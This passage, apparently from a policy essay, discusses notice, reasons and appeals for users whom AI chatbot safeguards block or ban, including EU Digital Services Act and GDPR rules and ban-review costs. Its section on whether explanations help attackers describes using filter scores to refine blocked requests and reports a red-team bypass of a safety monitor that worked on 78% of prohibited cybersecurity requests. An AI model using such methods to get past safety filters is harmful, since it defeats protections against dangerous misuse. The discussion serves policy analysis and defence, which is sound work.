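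Users have the most at stake when they are banned, but the staff time needed to review bans depends on when the review takes place. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 11.4 million bans before imposing them would have taken 1.9 million hours, or about 2,100 full-time staff for half a year. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 66,000 hours, or around 75 staff over the same period. A company therefore has a good argument against holding a hearing before every ban, but a poor one against prompt human review afterwards. It could also warn users before closing accounts that pose no immediate danger.

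An applicant for trusted access has a weaker interest than someone who loses an account she already relies on, but giving reasons for a refusal is especially easy and useful here. An honest freelancer who is told "We couldn't confirm your employer" knows what to send next. A second reviewer would then have new evidence, as in the document check.

### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users some of these protections. It covers chatbots only in part because it mainly regulates services that carry other people's content.

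A hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users, must give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts her for providing something illegal or against its terms. This includes suspending her account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the service applied, whether software was involved and how to contest the decision.

Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties. They must offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after a decision, and they can't leave complaints entirely to software. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage in good faith and generally pays the fees if the user wins, but the outcome isn't binding. Small firms are largely exempt from these platform duties.

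A private conversation with a chatbot isn't public, and a refusal withholds the company's own answer instead of removing the user's content. Most refusals and fallbacks therefore probably fall outside these rules, as does an age restriction that doesn't depend on a violation. The duty to give reasons is more likely to cover a ban for what someone typed, if storing conversations makes the chatbot a hosting service. Features for publishing or sharing chats come closest to falling under the platform rules.

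Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the Act covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. It describes the model's training and prompt classifiers as protections that apply to parts of the service the Act doesn't cover. On that reading, a European biologist whose question is rerouted to Opus has no right under the Act to an explanation or an outside review.

The Act also requires services to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. That is close to the information missing from Anthropic's ban figures, but this requirement covers only the parts of a service that fall under the Act.

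Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which isn't limited to any type of service, gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording that would make the contract exception easier to rely on.

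Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether a decision's effect counts as significant. A single fallback almost certainly doesn't, and being moved to ChatGPT's teenage version probably doesn't for most adults. A ban might, if someone needs the account for work. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court applied the article to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud, and found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. An AI company that wants to avoid the article therefore needs staff who actually examine cases. Only individuals have this right, so a laboratory that fails an identity check can't use it.

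### Do explanations help attackers?

The main objection to giving blocked users notice and reasons is that attackers can use them to learn what the filter allows. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a dangerous request and the filter blocks them all. If the filter also reports a score for each, he can see which version came closest to passing and build on it. An explanation that quotes the suspicious phrase would help him even more.

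Secrecy about individual blocks might slow an attacker down, and Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 would have hidden even the fact that a restriction applied. But determined people are more likely than ordinary users to discover a hidden restriction. An attacker can send the same request to two models and compare the answers, or check his logs as the Codex subscriber did, while most honest users will trust what they get.

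Attackers also make progress without being told why they were blocked. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's monitor blocking risky content. According to OpenAI, the testers found a general bypass in about ten hours, and it worked on 78% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests when they could try each up to 200 times. Withholding explanations evidently isn't enough to protect a filter, though a detailed explanation of every block might have helped the testers succeed sooner.

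The objection is stronger at some gates than at others. If OpenAI told a teenager that late-night use had led the model to flag her as a possible minor, she could change her hours. But an adult can show a passport without knowing why she was flagged, so withholding the reason does her little harm. Someone contesting a ban does need to know what she is accused of doing. A virologist falls in between, since she mainly needs to know that biology safeguards caused the switch and how to get approval for her work.

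A company can often give users a useful explanation while keeping scores and trigger phrases secret. It can tell them that it restricted the request, what the general subject was, what the consequence is and how to contest the decision. OpenAI seems to tell users less than it used to. It mentioned possible cybersecurity or biological risk in its older notices, but in the newer one it says only that the request needs additional safety checks. A user who doesn't know which subject caused the check can't easily tell which programme to apply to.

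A company could also notify the user at once but send a fuller explanation a week later. An attacker who tests one change at a time would then get only about 50 detailed answers a year from each account. With 1,000 accounts he would get 50,000, so the delay works only if new accounts are hard to open. A delayed explanation also does little for a researcher whose deadline comes before it arrives. It suits bans, where a person may need the account for years, better than single blocked questions.

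For the most sensitive cases, a third party could see the full reasons and tell the user only whether the decision was sound. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, but not necessarily to the algorithm. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a regulator or a court, which would decide what she could see.

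An outside reviewer of a biosecurity filter would need biology expertise and strict security, because a leak of the full rules would help attackers more than any single explanation would. Such reviews would also be slow and expensive, so they could cover bans and refused applications still in dispute after the company's own review, but not every fallback. Even if only 1% of Anthropic's 398,000 appellants sought outside review, there would be nearly 4,000 cases in six months.
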